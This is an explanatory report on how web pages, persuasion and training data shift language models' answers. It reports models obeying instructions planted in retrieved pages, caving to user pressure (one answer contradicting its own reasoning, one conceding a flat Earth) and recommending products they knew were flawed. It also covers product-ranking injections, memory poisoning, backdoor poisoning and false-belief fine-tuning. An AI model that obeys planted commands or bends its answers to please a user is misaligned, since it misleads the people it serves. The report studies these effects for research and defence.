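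When the sentence appeared alone, most of the models adopted it almost regardless of how well known the subject was. Some of the sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Claude adopted the false answer for all but about four of the 450 questions. If a model gives such a claim a prior probability of 0.1%, the sentence would have to multiply the claim's odds by about 1,000 just to make it as likely as not.

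But the models may have treated the prompt as a reading exercise rather than weighed evidence. When a prompt states who directed a film and then asks who directed it, the natural response is to repeat the name. The last column supports this explanation, at least for the first three models. They almost always gave their own answer when told to, so the false sentence had not erased what they had learned or made it inaccessible.

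The effect of the earlier answer is odd from a Bayesian point of view, because a model learns nothing about a film from seeing its own answer again. However, the prompt in that version also pointed out the disagreement, which may have led the model to compare the two answers. DeepSeek's figures there are low partly because it gave neither answer 25.5% of the time.

The study is a preprint, and its sole author does not report whether the models reasoned before answering. Without documents, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, which means many of their priors were weak or wrong. The threshold for the best-known group was only 2,893 page views a month. The results suggest that GPT-5.5 defers heavily to a lone source on ordinary factual questions, but they do not show that it would do so on a fact as well known as Paris being the capital of France.

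These figures show no increase in resistance to a single false source since GPT-4, although the experiments differ too much to establish a trend. *DenialRAG* (2026) tentatively suggests that newer models may check retrieved claims against their own knowledge more. If so, the models in the table did little of this without prompting. Naphade found that larger models adapted somewhat less to documents. Small models remain vulnerable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three of them passages with a planted wrong answer. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 36.2% were otherwise wrong, and 4.3% were right.

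Changing the instructions made far more difference than switching between the three commercial models. So the chance that a model adopts a page's claim after reading it, P(M|E), depends partly on the developer's standing instructions, which web authors cannot change and usually cannot see. Wu, Wu and Zou also found that GPT-4 followed excerpts less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement. But if developers told models to distrust every page, the models would also reject true corrections and recent news.

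### When a user keeps arguing

A user who believes a web page can keep arguing for its claims after the model has read it. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Earth is Flat because* that most earlier studies tested models with a single message, although models' answers may change over a conversation. They showed that persuasive conversations could lead models to accept misinformation even on questions the models had first answered correctly.

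In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues tested both misleading arguments and valid corrections. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o scored only 27.32% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Persuasion tests need valid corrections, just as experiments with documents need true documents, because a model that never changed its mind would resist misleading arguments but also reject valid corrections, which would make it a bad assistant.

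Reasoning models, which are newer models that write out their reasoning before answering, are mostly better at withstanding pressure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine of them 700 factual questions with four options each. After each correct answer, the model received eight replies in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to trust, claims that experts or most people disagreed, and suggestions of a particular wrong answer. None of the replies gave evidence about the question itself.

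| Model | Right answers that it abandoned at least once | Average accuracy over the eight replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33 of 578 | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 103 of 640 | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 260 of 643 | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 347 of 664 | 86.3% |

GPT-4o, the older model used for comparison, averaged 91.3%. Eight of the nine reasoning models did significantly better than GPT-4o on a score that penalizes early mistakes most. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy and often returned to the right answer later in the conversation.

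Li, Krishnan and Padman say that suggesting a particular wrong answer was effective against every model. This is doubtful, because they attribute only two of Grok-3's 46 failures to such a suggestion. Claims of expertise were generally the least effective.

A user's doubt is some evidence that an answer is wrong, because people are probably more likely to question wrong answers. But it is weak evidence, and in this experiment the doubt was unrelated to whether the answer was right. A well-supported document gives a model a better reason to change its answer than a user being upset does.

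In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), the same researchers tried to distinguish between a model giving in to the user and a model changing its conclusion. They compared the final answers of Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, with the conclusions in its written reasoning. In one conversation about where tonsillar tissue occurs, the user asked whether the model was sure. The model again reached the correct option, C, in its reasoning but answered D.

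When Qwen first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still reached the right answer in 50.7% of cases on the same 700 questions. The 95% confidence interval is wide (39% to 62%) because the model rarely switched. With reasoning turned off, the figure was 12.8%, but the model switched on 30.1% of questions instead of 12.0%. Reasoning thus made Qwen switch less often, but in many of the remaining failures its reply contradicted its reasoning.

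Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. Still, if a model works out the right answer in its written reasoning and then gives the user a wrong one, it makes little sense to say the user has convinced it. An experimenter who looked only at final answers would have counted these cases as successful persuasion.

### How deep does the change go?

If a text changes a model's belief, as this report uses the term, the model's answers to related questions should change too. For example, a model that has adopted a page's false claim about who directed a film should also include the film when it lists the falsely named director's works.

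*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) calls a belief central to the extent that other beliefs depend on it. The belief that the Earth is round is a good example, because navigation, astronomy and time zones all assume it. In one of the paper's conversations, DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 conceded that the Earth is flat after the user made it a matter of personal trust. The concession seems more like a performance than a conclusion about geography. A useful next step would be to ask the model to plan a flight or explain why it is night in Tokyo when it is day in London. If it still used a round Earth, the concession would have changed little beyond what the model said about the Earth's shape.

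Jeripity Venkata's instruction to use prior knowledge also tests, in a limited way, how deeply a text changes a model. Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted nearly every false sentence by default, but they usually gave their own answers when told to use prior knowledge, even with the false sentence still in the context. The text had therefore changed their default answer without changing what they could recall from training. Llama and DeepSeek returned to their own answers much less often, perhaps because they are worse at following the instruction.

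Another check is to repeat the original question after the argument. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested whether persuasive conversations change a model's stated beliefs in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*. In their GPT-4o-mini examples, they confirmed each change by asking the original question again without the persuasive text. This helps rule out a polite concession that lasts only one reply. But the check can detect persuasion only if some of the conversation remains in the context. If the context is empty, the model has the same weights and input as before the conversation, so any difference in its answer must come from random sampling.

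For the same reason, clearing the context removes every effect described here. A web page can still mislead many people without any lasting change to the model, because an AI search system may fetch it again for the next user who asks.

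## Are instructions and machine-tuned text a form of persuasion?

Most of the documents in the experiments so far made a claim that the model either adopted or didn't. But a page can also change an answer without giving the model a reason. It may contain a command addressed to the model, or a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader but makes a certain answer more likely. All of these count as persuasion under Nguyen and colleagues' persuasion score, which measures only how far a text moves the probability of an answer. But they work in different ways, so a filter that stops one kind may miss another.

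### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a search tool that joins the retrieved product information and the user's question into one text and feeds it to the model. Developers usually mark where the user's message and the documents begin, and train the model to treat these parts differently. But the markers are just more text, and training only makes the model likely to respect them. A command on a web page may therefore have some of the force of a command from the user. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a "blurred distinction between instructions and data."

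Meaningless strings exploit a different weakness. The model computes its next word from everything in the context, including sequences no person would write, and training on ordinary writing does little to control how it responds to those. An automated search can therefore try huge numbers of sequences and keep the ones that happen to make the model favour a product.

### Persuading, instructing and exploiting

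Two checks help to distinguish these cases. The first is to reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether it still works. The second is to see whether the text offers a reason that the model would accept if asked about it openly, for example by asking in a new conversation whether a 30-hour battery counts in favour of a hearing aid.

A claim about the battery passes both checks, so "persuade" is the right word for its effect. A false claim passes too, even if it is a lie, because a longer battery life would be a good reason if it were real.

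An embedded instruction passes only the first check. Its effect depends on its meaning, since a reworded command is still a command, but a seller's wish to be ranked first is no reason to rank it first. A model that complies has obeyed the seller rather than been persuaded. Obedience is fine when the instruction comes from the user or the developer, whom the model is supposed to serve, but whoever wrote a retrieved page has no such authority.

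A machine-tuned string fails both checks because it has no meaning to reword and contains no reason. It works by exploiting a flaw in the model.

The checks are rough. Phrasing can also change the effect of an honest argument, as the rewriting experiments suggest. The second check has to be about the reason itself, because models are poor at reporting which page convinced them. Some texts also fall in between, such as the heading with the user's question that Wan and colleagues added to passages, which was meaningful but wasn't evidence.

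### The early experiments

Kumar and Lakkaraju gave Llama 2, an open model, a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended a $199 machine until the researchers added a machine-tuned string to that machine's listing. With the string added, the model usually listed it first. In one answer, the model gave the correct price and then called the machine relatively inexpensive. The string contained nothing about affordability, so the model generated its own bad reason for a choice the string had caused.

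The effect also depended on the order in which the products were listed, although a good reason to buy a coffee machine would hold in any order. When the researchers shuffled the list in 200 trials, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of them. For an $89 machine that usually came second, a string tuned on one fixed order lowered its rank about as often as it raised it once the order changed. Strings tuned on shuffled lists were much more robust, but they still gave no reason to buy the machine.

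Pfrommer and colleagues studied instructions. They collected manufacturers' pages for 50 kinds of product, put eight competing products in the context, and injected a prompt into the page of a low-ranked one. A second language model had refined the prompt over many attempts. According to Martinez, the prompt raised that product by about three places on a Perplexity model with web access. The researchers gave Perplexity the addresses of the pages, so the test measures the prompt's effect after retrieval, not whether Perplexity would have found the page itself.

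Nestaas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested commercial search products and assistants that choose between plugins. Martinez reports that their injected text raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The assistants were up to 7.2 times as likely to select a plugin with such text as a comparable competitor. Nestaas and colleagues also found that each seller has a reason to copy a rival who does this, but all products lose search presence as the practice spreads. This is worse for sellers than the competition in rewriting, where one page's gain in rank was another's loss.

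All three studies are evidence against the strong retrieval-only thesis. A string that added no facts still changed Llama 2's recommendations. But this is little help to an author who wants to know whether clear writing or good evidence persuades models.

### Strings compared with reviews and reasoning

In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared strings to added text that looks like ordinary writing. They tested their method, CORE, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, using lists of ten products from Amazon's search. In each list, they tried to promote the last product, which otherwise never reached the model's top five.

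They added either a machine-tuned string, reasoning that compared the products, or a review written as if by a satisfied buyer. For beauty products on GPT-4o, the string moved the last-ranked product to first place in 37.0% of trials, compared with 82.0% for reasoning and 85.0% for reviews. Across all four models and 15 product categories, the best kind of text averaged 80.3%.

Meaningful text therefore did far better than meaningless text, although the comparison was uneven. Jin and colleagues tuned the strings on Llama 3.1 8B, a small stand-in for the commercial models, but revised the reasoning and reviews using feedback from the model under test. The strings might have done better with the same advantage.

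It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the reasons given in the added passages. The passages made the target's entry longer and tied it more closely to the user's request, which could help even if the arguments were poor. A useful control would be a passage with the same length and layout but irrelevant arguments. If it worked as well, calling the effect persuasion would overstate what the arguments did.

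*CORE Explained*, the University of Illinois' summary of the work for general readers, describes the reviews as "review-style supporting evidence." But a language model wrote them, and the purchases in them never happened. Insofar as the reviews influence a model through what they claim, they persuade it by deceit.

### Flawed products in recommendation agents

A higher rank does no harm if the product suits the buyer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested whether sellers' texts can get models to recommend unsuitable products. They wrote 600 shopping requests with checkable requirements, for things such as baby monitors and office chairs, and collected candidate products and web sources for each. GPT-5.5 labelled how well each product met the request, and the researchers checked a sample of 60 cases by hand.

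In each trial, they replaced one source about an inferior product with a text that a seller might write, and left every other source truthful. They tested 22 variants, built from seven tactics. Some tactics changed the content, such as by leaving out a flaw. Others made claims look better supported than they were, or addressed the model directly. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the inferior product entered the top three with a truthful text and with each of four variants.

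| Seller's text | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, with the flaw stated | 3.4 | 8.1 | 12.7 |
| Emphasis on awards and popularity | 79.3 | 73.4 | 89.0 |
| False claim to meet a requirement | 75.4 | 76.1 | 84.2 |
| Comparison that omits the flaw | 84.0 | 82.2 | 91.6 |
| Instructions to AI systems | 76.3 | 81.3 | 95.5 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, was only slightly more resistant, with an average of 72.6% over the eight variants designed to look realistic. The best products mostly kept their places, so a bad option usually appeared alongside good ones. But the model's first choice was often the bad one. On Gemma, the share of first choices that broke one of the buyer's requirements rose from 16.9% to 75.6%.

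Texts without any instruction to the model did about as well as the text with one. Warning the models to ignore instructions in their sources also made little difference, changing the average rate by −2.2 to +3.0 percentage points. This suggests that most of the effect did not come from the models following instructions in the text, though they may have failed to follow the warning.

Prominence may be a simpler explanation for the similar rates. All eight realistic variants, including the four in the table, used formatting, headings or repeated search terms to make the product more prominent, which could account for much of the effect in every row. Like Wan and colleagues' heading, prominence is not a reason to recommend a product.

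Wen and colleagues also checked whether Gemma's answers recognized the product's flaw. The product reached the top three 92.8% of the time when the answer missed the flaw, and 58.6% of the time when the answer still recognized it. Where the answer missed the flaw, the text may have misled the model about the product. But where Gemma recognized the flaw and recommended the product anyway, the text's effect is hard to describe as a change of belief about whether the product was suitable.

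### How much of this text survives retrieval?

All of these experiments guaranteed the altered text a place in the context. Yin, Wang and colleagues removed that guarantee in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026). They applied seven published methods to Amazon listings, rebuilt the search index with the altered listings, and ran a full pipeline. A retriever selected ten products, then Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reranked them, kept five, and recommended three of those. The reranker would normally have put each target product tenth, so without the added text it would not have reached the recommendation step.

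The table averages their results for keyword and dense retrieval. The last column, P(M|E), is the fourth column divided by the third. All figures are percentages.

| Added text | Retrieved | Reached the final model | Recommended | Recommended if it got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 72 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' refined prompt | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 94 |
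| Reasoning, from CORE | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 79 |
| Review, from CORE | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 76 |
| Machine-tuned strings (three methods) | 74.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests greatly overstated the threat, which is clearly right for fixed instructions. Their success rate was 43.5% when the researchers held the retrieved set fixed, but 14.8% when the retriever had to find the listing, because the added command weakened the listing's match with the query. The success rate for reasoning rose from 49.5% to 53.5%. The reasoning text repeated the user's query several times, which helped the retriever find the listing.

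The strings succeeded in only about 2% of cases even with the retrieved set fixed, so retrieval does not explain their failure. They failed because the reranker rarely put them in the top five. Their makers had designed them to influence a final answer, not a reranking.

The last column also shows that the final model contributed little. It recommended three of the five products it received, so one chosen at random would be recommended 60% of the time. Instructions, reasoning and reviews did only moderately better. Most of their benefit came earlier, when the reranker moved a listing from tenth place into the top five. This formally counts as a change in exposure, even though the reranker was a language model responding to the added text.

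Yin and colleagues call all seven methods prompt injection, although a review that gives no orders is not an injection in the usual sense. Consistent with this, a standard filter for injected instructions, rated on a scale from 0 to 100% that accounts for both missed texts and false alarms, scored 95.6% for fixed instructions, 0.5% for reviews and zero for reasoning. A version that they retrained on examples of the attacks did well on all seven.

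The researchers tested one small model, which they chose partly because it is easy to manipulate, and one kind of search. The results do not show that strings would fail on every system, or that reviews would succeed half the time on a commercial one.

### Instructions that an assistant remembers

Outside the laboratory, companies are already trying to instruct assistants. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have a button for summarizing the page with AI, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message. The message requests the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, mostly by examining links in email, Microsoft found 50 such messages from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold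 security products. Free tools for making the buttons are available online.

These instructions do not depend on retrieval. When a visitor clicks the link, the command arrives as part of the visitor's message, so even a model that perfectly distinguished its user from a web page might follow it. Microsoft notes that injected text in web pages, emails and documents can also alter an assistant's memory, but the companies it observed used links.

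Assistants with a memory feature save facts about a user and use them in later conversations, so a stored recommendation can come up again long after the click, without any change to the model's weights. It starts as an instruction to save something, but later looks like a fact about the user, namely that they trust a certain company. A good assistant should take its user's preferences into account, so it would accept this false preference as a reason.

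Microsoft did not measure how often the messages worked. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases on its own assistant, Copilot. The report is good evidence that companies are attempting this, but not that many assistants have given biased advice as a result.

### Where optimization becomes manipulation

Martinez argues that optimization and manipulation "share a channel." A helpful rewrite, an injected instruction and a machine-tuned string all change the text that the system processes, and all aim to make a source more visible. Neither the method of delivery nor the goal can therefore separate acceptable edits from abuse. Martinez proposes four conditions for an acceptable edit:

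- the facts and their qualifications remain true;
- any statistics, reviews and references are genuine;
- the text informs the user and contains no hidden commands to the model;
- the author discloses any commercial interest and treats competitors fairly.

These conditions concern the author's conduct, whereas the distinction between persuading, instructing and exploiting concerns how the text affects the model. An invented review persuades, but it fails the second condition. A machine-tuned string may change no facts on the page and contain no recognizable command. Martinez still rules out strings aimed at the model, which is reasonable because they don't inform the user.

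An edit could meet all four conditions and still mislead a model. In *SafeGEO*, text about awards and popularity put an unsuitable product in Gemma's top three in 79.3% of trials. A seller with real awards could write something similar on a page it openly owns, state the product's limitations, and say nothing false about its rivals. Few people would call that manipulation. If the model then recommended the product to someone it did not suit, the model would be mainly at fault.

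## Can published text change the model itself through training?

A page in the training data could have a more lasting effect than a retrieved one, because it helps set the model's weights. It would change P(M|not E), the chance that the model makes a claim without the page in context, and it would do so for every user.

### From a web page to the weights

Collecting training data usually starts with crawlers, programs that download web pages. Common Crawl, a large public source, has saved billions of pages over many years. Researchers filter these pages for quality and remove duplicates to make datasets such as FineWeb, whose English version contains over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

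A page can drop out at any of these steps. Its site may block crawlers, or a filter may reject it as poor text. But duplicates often survive, because FineWeb removes them only within each crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state-run and public media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would have left 58 million. A page that stays online can therefore enter the training data several times without any effort from its author.

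Training on a page shifts the weights slightly, so that the page's words become more likely. Imagine a model with a single weight, w, which it uses to predict whether "unsafe" comes after "The Harlow kettle is":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

With a step size of 0.1, each page that has "unsafe" in that place raises w by 0.1 × (1 − p), and each page with a different word lowers it by 0.1 × p. If p starts at 1%, one page with "unsafe" raises it to about 1.1%, and it takes about 56 such pages in a row to reach 50%. When pages disagree, p eventually settles around the share of pages that have "unsafe," because the increases and decreases in w balance there. The number of pages determines how quickly the model learns the claim.

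Real models have billions of weights and generalize from related text, so they do not simply count sentences. But the toy model is useful for interpreting the experiments below.

After this stage, called pretraining, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and then releases it, possibly months after the crawl. If the page has affected the model, the page's claim appears in answers without a citation, and users cannot find out where it came from.

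### How few documents are enough?

The most widely discussed number comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

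Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more clean data, following a standard rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

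The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

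Before this study, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. The toy model suggests another reason why the extra clean data may not protect larger models. Presumably no clean document contained the trigger, so gibberish always followed it, however much clean data the researchers added.

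A false claim about a real subject competes with other pages about it. If 50,000 pages call a kettle safe, 250 pages that call it unsafe make up 0.5% of the total. If only five other pages mention the kettle, the same 250 make up 98%. The finding therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model repeat a false claim. It may apply better to claims about a new product or an invented term, though the experiment did not test any claims.

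The experiment also left out the steps that would be hardest for an outsider. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a quality filter might well discard a page that is half gibberish. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the English FineWeb dataset alone is about 58 times that size. They measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, before any training to follow instructions.

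Later training can weaken a backdoor. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues took a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents, but they could not explain this pattern.

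### Planting a false belief

Studies of synthetic document fine-tuning address belief more directly. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) adapted the method from Wang and colleagues (2025) and tested how deeply it instilled the claims.

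For each of 24 false facts, the researchers first described a world in which the fact was true, with background and supporting reasons. A language model turned this description into textbook passages, news articles, academic papers and other documents, then criticized and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and used the most effective one on the unmodified model.

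One false fact was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the models had learned to do more than repeat this claim, the researchers asked for smart-oven code and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Both the trained models and the prompted ones generally used the false facts in tasks like these.

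The difference appeared when the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted models dropped the false facts much more often than the trained models, which mostly kept repeating them. The trained models also kept repeating them in four-turn debates against another model that pointed out contradictions, and sometimes tried to persuade that model.

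This is a stronger change than the one Jeripity Venkata observed from false sentences in the context, because the false fact has become part of the model's prior knowledge. It counts as a belief in the working sense.

More reasoning did not help much either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the facts and had it generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that recipes often use 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

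Some facts were harder to plant than others, depending on how plausible they were. Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal numbers. For the strictest version of this test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training |
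|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived challenges; the strict probe could not detect any of these |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived challenges; the strict probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but the strict probe detected it |
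| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often broke down under scrutiny |

The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text about it. The model tended to use the claim in some tasks but did not have a settled belief in it.

The results for recent events look stronger than they are. The true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions they had not happened, so many of the unmodified model's answers already matched the false versions. The researchers also left out answers that a judging model found ambiguous, which would make a model's belief look firmer than it is if the model hedges when unsure.

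Models generalized much better when trained on many different kinds of document than when trained on paraphrases of the original description. By contrast, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that for text in the model's context, paraphrases were more effective than added detail.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same depth without training a new model for each fact. The researchers trained a model to write documents consistent with whatever facts its system prompt stated, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. The trained model accepted prompted facts more readily than an ordinary model does, but it still gave them up when a user pushed back over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about one fact held on to it better. So even a model trained to accept claims in its context believes them less firmly than claims learned in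 its weights.

### What an outsider's page lacks

A developer who fine-tunes a model controls training conditions that an outsider does not. In the main experiment by Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents supported the false fact, and the researchers could change the method and try again. If each document had 1,000 tokens, all 40,000 documents would make up about 0.0003% of English FineWeb, among all the pages there that give the right baking temperature.

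The order of training also favours the developer. Later examples tend to influence the weights more, because each update can partly undo earlier ones. The model was trained on the synthetic documents last, while a web page usually enters during pretraining, before a lot more training.

An outsider therefore has the best chance of influencing a model through training by repeating a plausible claim, on a subject that few other pages cover, in many kinds of documents over a long period. This is hard for a marketer but much easier for a government that runs news agencies.

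### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether published text already changes models through training. Five of their six studies are about China, where the government's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print. The researchers had 530,694 of these articles, plus 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official doctrine.

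The researchers first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. By comparing five-word sequences, they matched 3.1 million of its roughly 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest presumably contained copies of the official text, so filtering out state media sites would have missed most of it.

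This also explains why estimates of state media in training data vary. Li, Haider and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, which made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages in their dataset. Twelve percent of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The match is partly luck, because the two teams used different datasets and lists of sites, but it suggests that most official text in Chinese training data comes from other people's websites.

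Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues checked for signs of memorization. They gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the official text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

The controlled experiment used Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. The researchers continued its training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds, then trained every version to follow instructions in the same way, in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers about China with those of a model not trained on the extra documents. When answering in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the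 time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. One contained state-controlled news that covered the same topics but was not scripted by the government, and the other contained randomly selected Chinese web pages. After training each version of the model on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The answer was still yes after training on web pages, but it changed to a hybrid system after unscripted news and to a democracy after scripted articles.

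No page was in the context, so training must have caused the change. The experiment is good evidence that published text can change a model's answers through training. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in commercial models, because the official articles were among the last documents the model learned from and there were few other Chinese texts to dilute their effect. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the articles coming so late in training and describe the result as a plausible mechanism.

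For commercial models, the researchers compared answers to the same question in Chinese and English. If state media affects the weights, its effect should be larger in the language it uses. Nine research assistants compared translated pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each was originally in. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% of the time on other questions.

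The gap may also exist because ordinary Chinese writers think better of their government than English writers do, which a model would learn too. The sixth study addresses this by comparing 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers tended to be in its own language compared with English. This is consistent with governments influencing the training data, but the result is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways. Waight and colleagues also repeated the memorization test and the language comparisons on newer models for the paper's website and got the same overall results.

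The supply of text may be shifting towards state-controlled media. Li, Haider and colleagues classified state media outlets as editorially independent or controlled. In English crawls, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump at the end of that period occurred mainly because independent publishers started blocking crawlers.

Despite that 93%, all state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The 93% also depends on the researchers' choice to apply 2025 labels to every year. The 2025 list reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe as controlled. With labels from 2022, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

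Small languages are more exposed. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the dataset and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages in each language came from controlled outlets. The toy model suggests that a publisher's share of the pages on a topic matters more than its total output, so a government could have much more influence on answers in Uyghur than in English. Li, Haider and colleagues did not test this by training models on these pages. When they put a country's state media in the context, models' answers on territorial disputes moved toward that country's claims, which shows that the articles can also influence answers through retrieval.

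### Did the Pravda network groom chatbots?

It is harder to tell which route is at work for the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed designed to influence chatbots instead of people, a practice it called "LLM grooming."

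A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that pushing such narratives could "change worldwide AI."

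A chatbot that finds a Pravda article through a search and repeats it would count toward the 33% even if its weights contained nothing from the network. The summary by Sadeghi and Blachez refers to "retrieved data" and to search results as well as crawlers. Many people nevertheless took the figure as proof that the network had got into the models' training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had influenced chatbots by entering their training data. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Newport and Jankowicz, 2025), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, included a caption that described the network as "internally corrupting large-language models."

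In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report their own April 2025 audit, which found a much lower rate. The table includes details of the NewsGuard audit from a copy of the full report in the AI Incident Database.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign version | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
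| Answers | 450 | 416 (each prompt 32 times) |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Other results | 48.22% debunked the claim, 18.22% gave no answer | 8% linked to a Pravda site |

The prompts explain some of the difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, and Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request is following instructions, which doesn't show that it treats the claim as true. The overall rate does not show how much each kind of prompt contributed.

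Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for counting some answers even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. It is hard to know how much the second criticism matters, because NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims.

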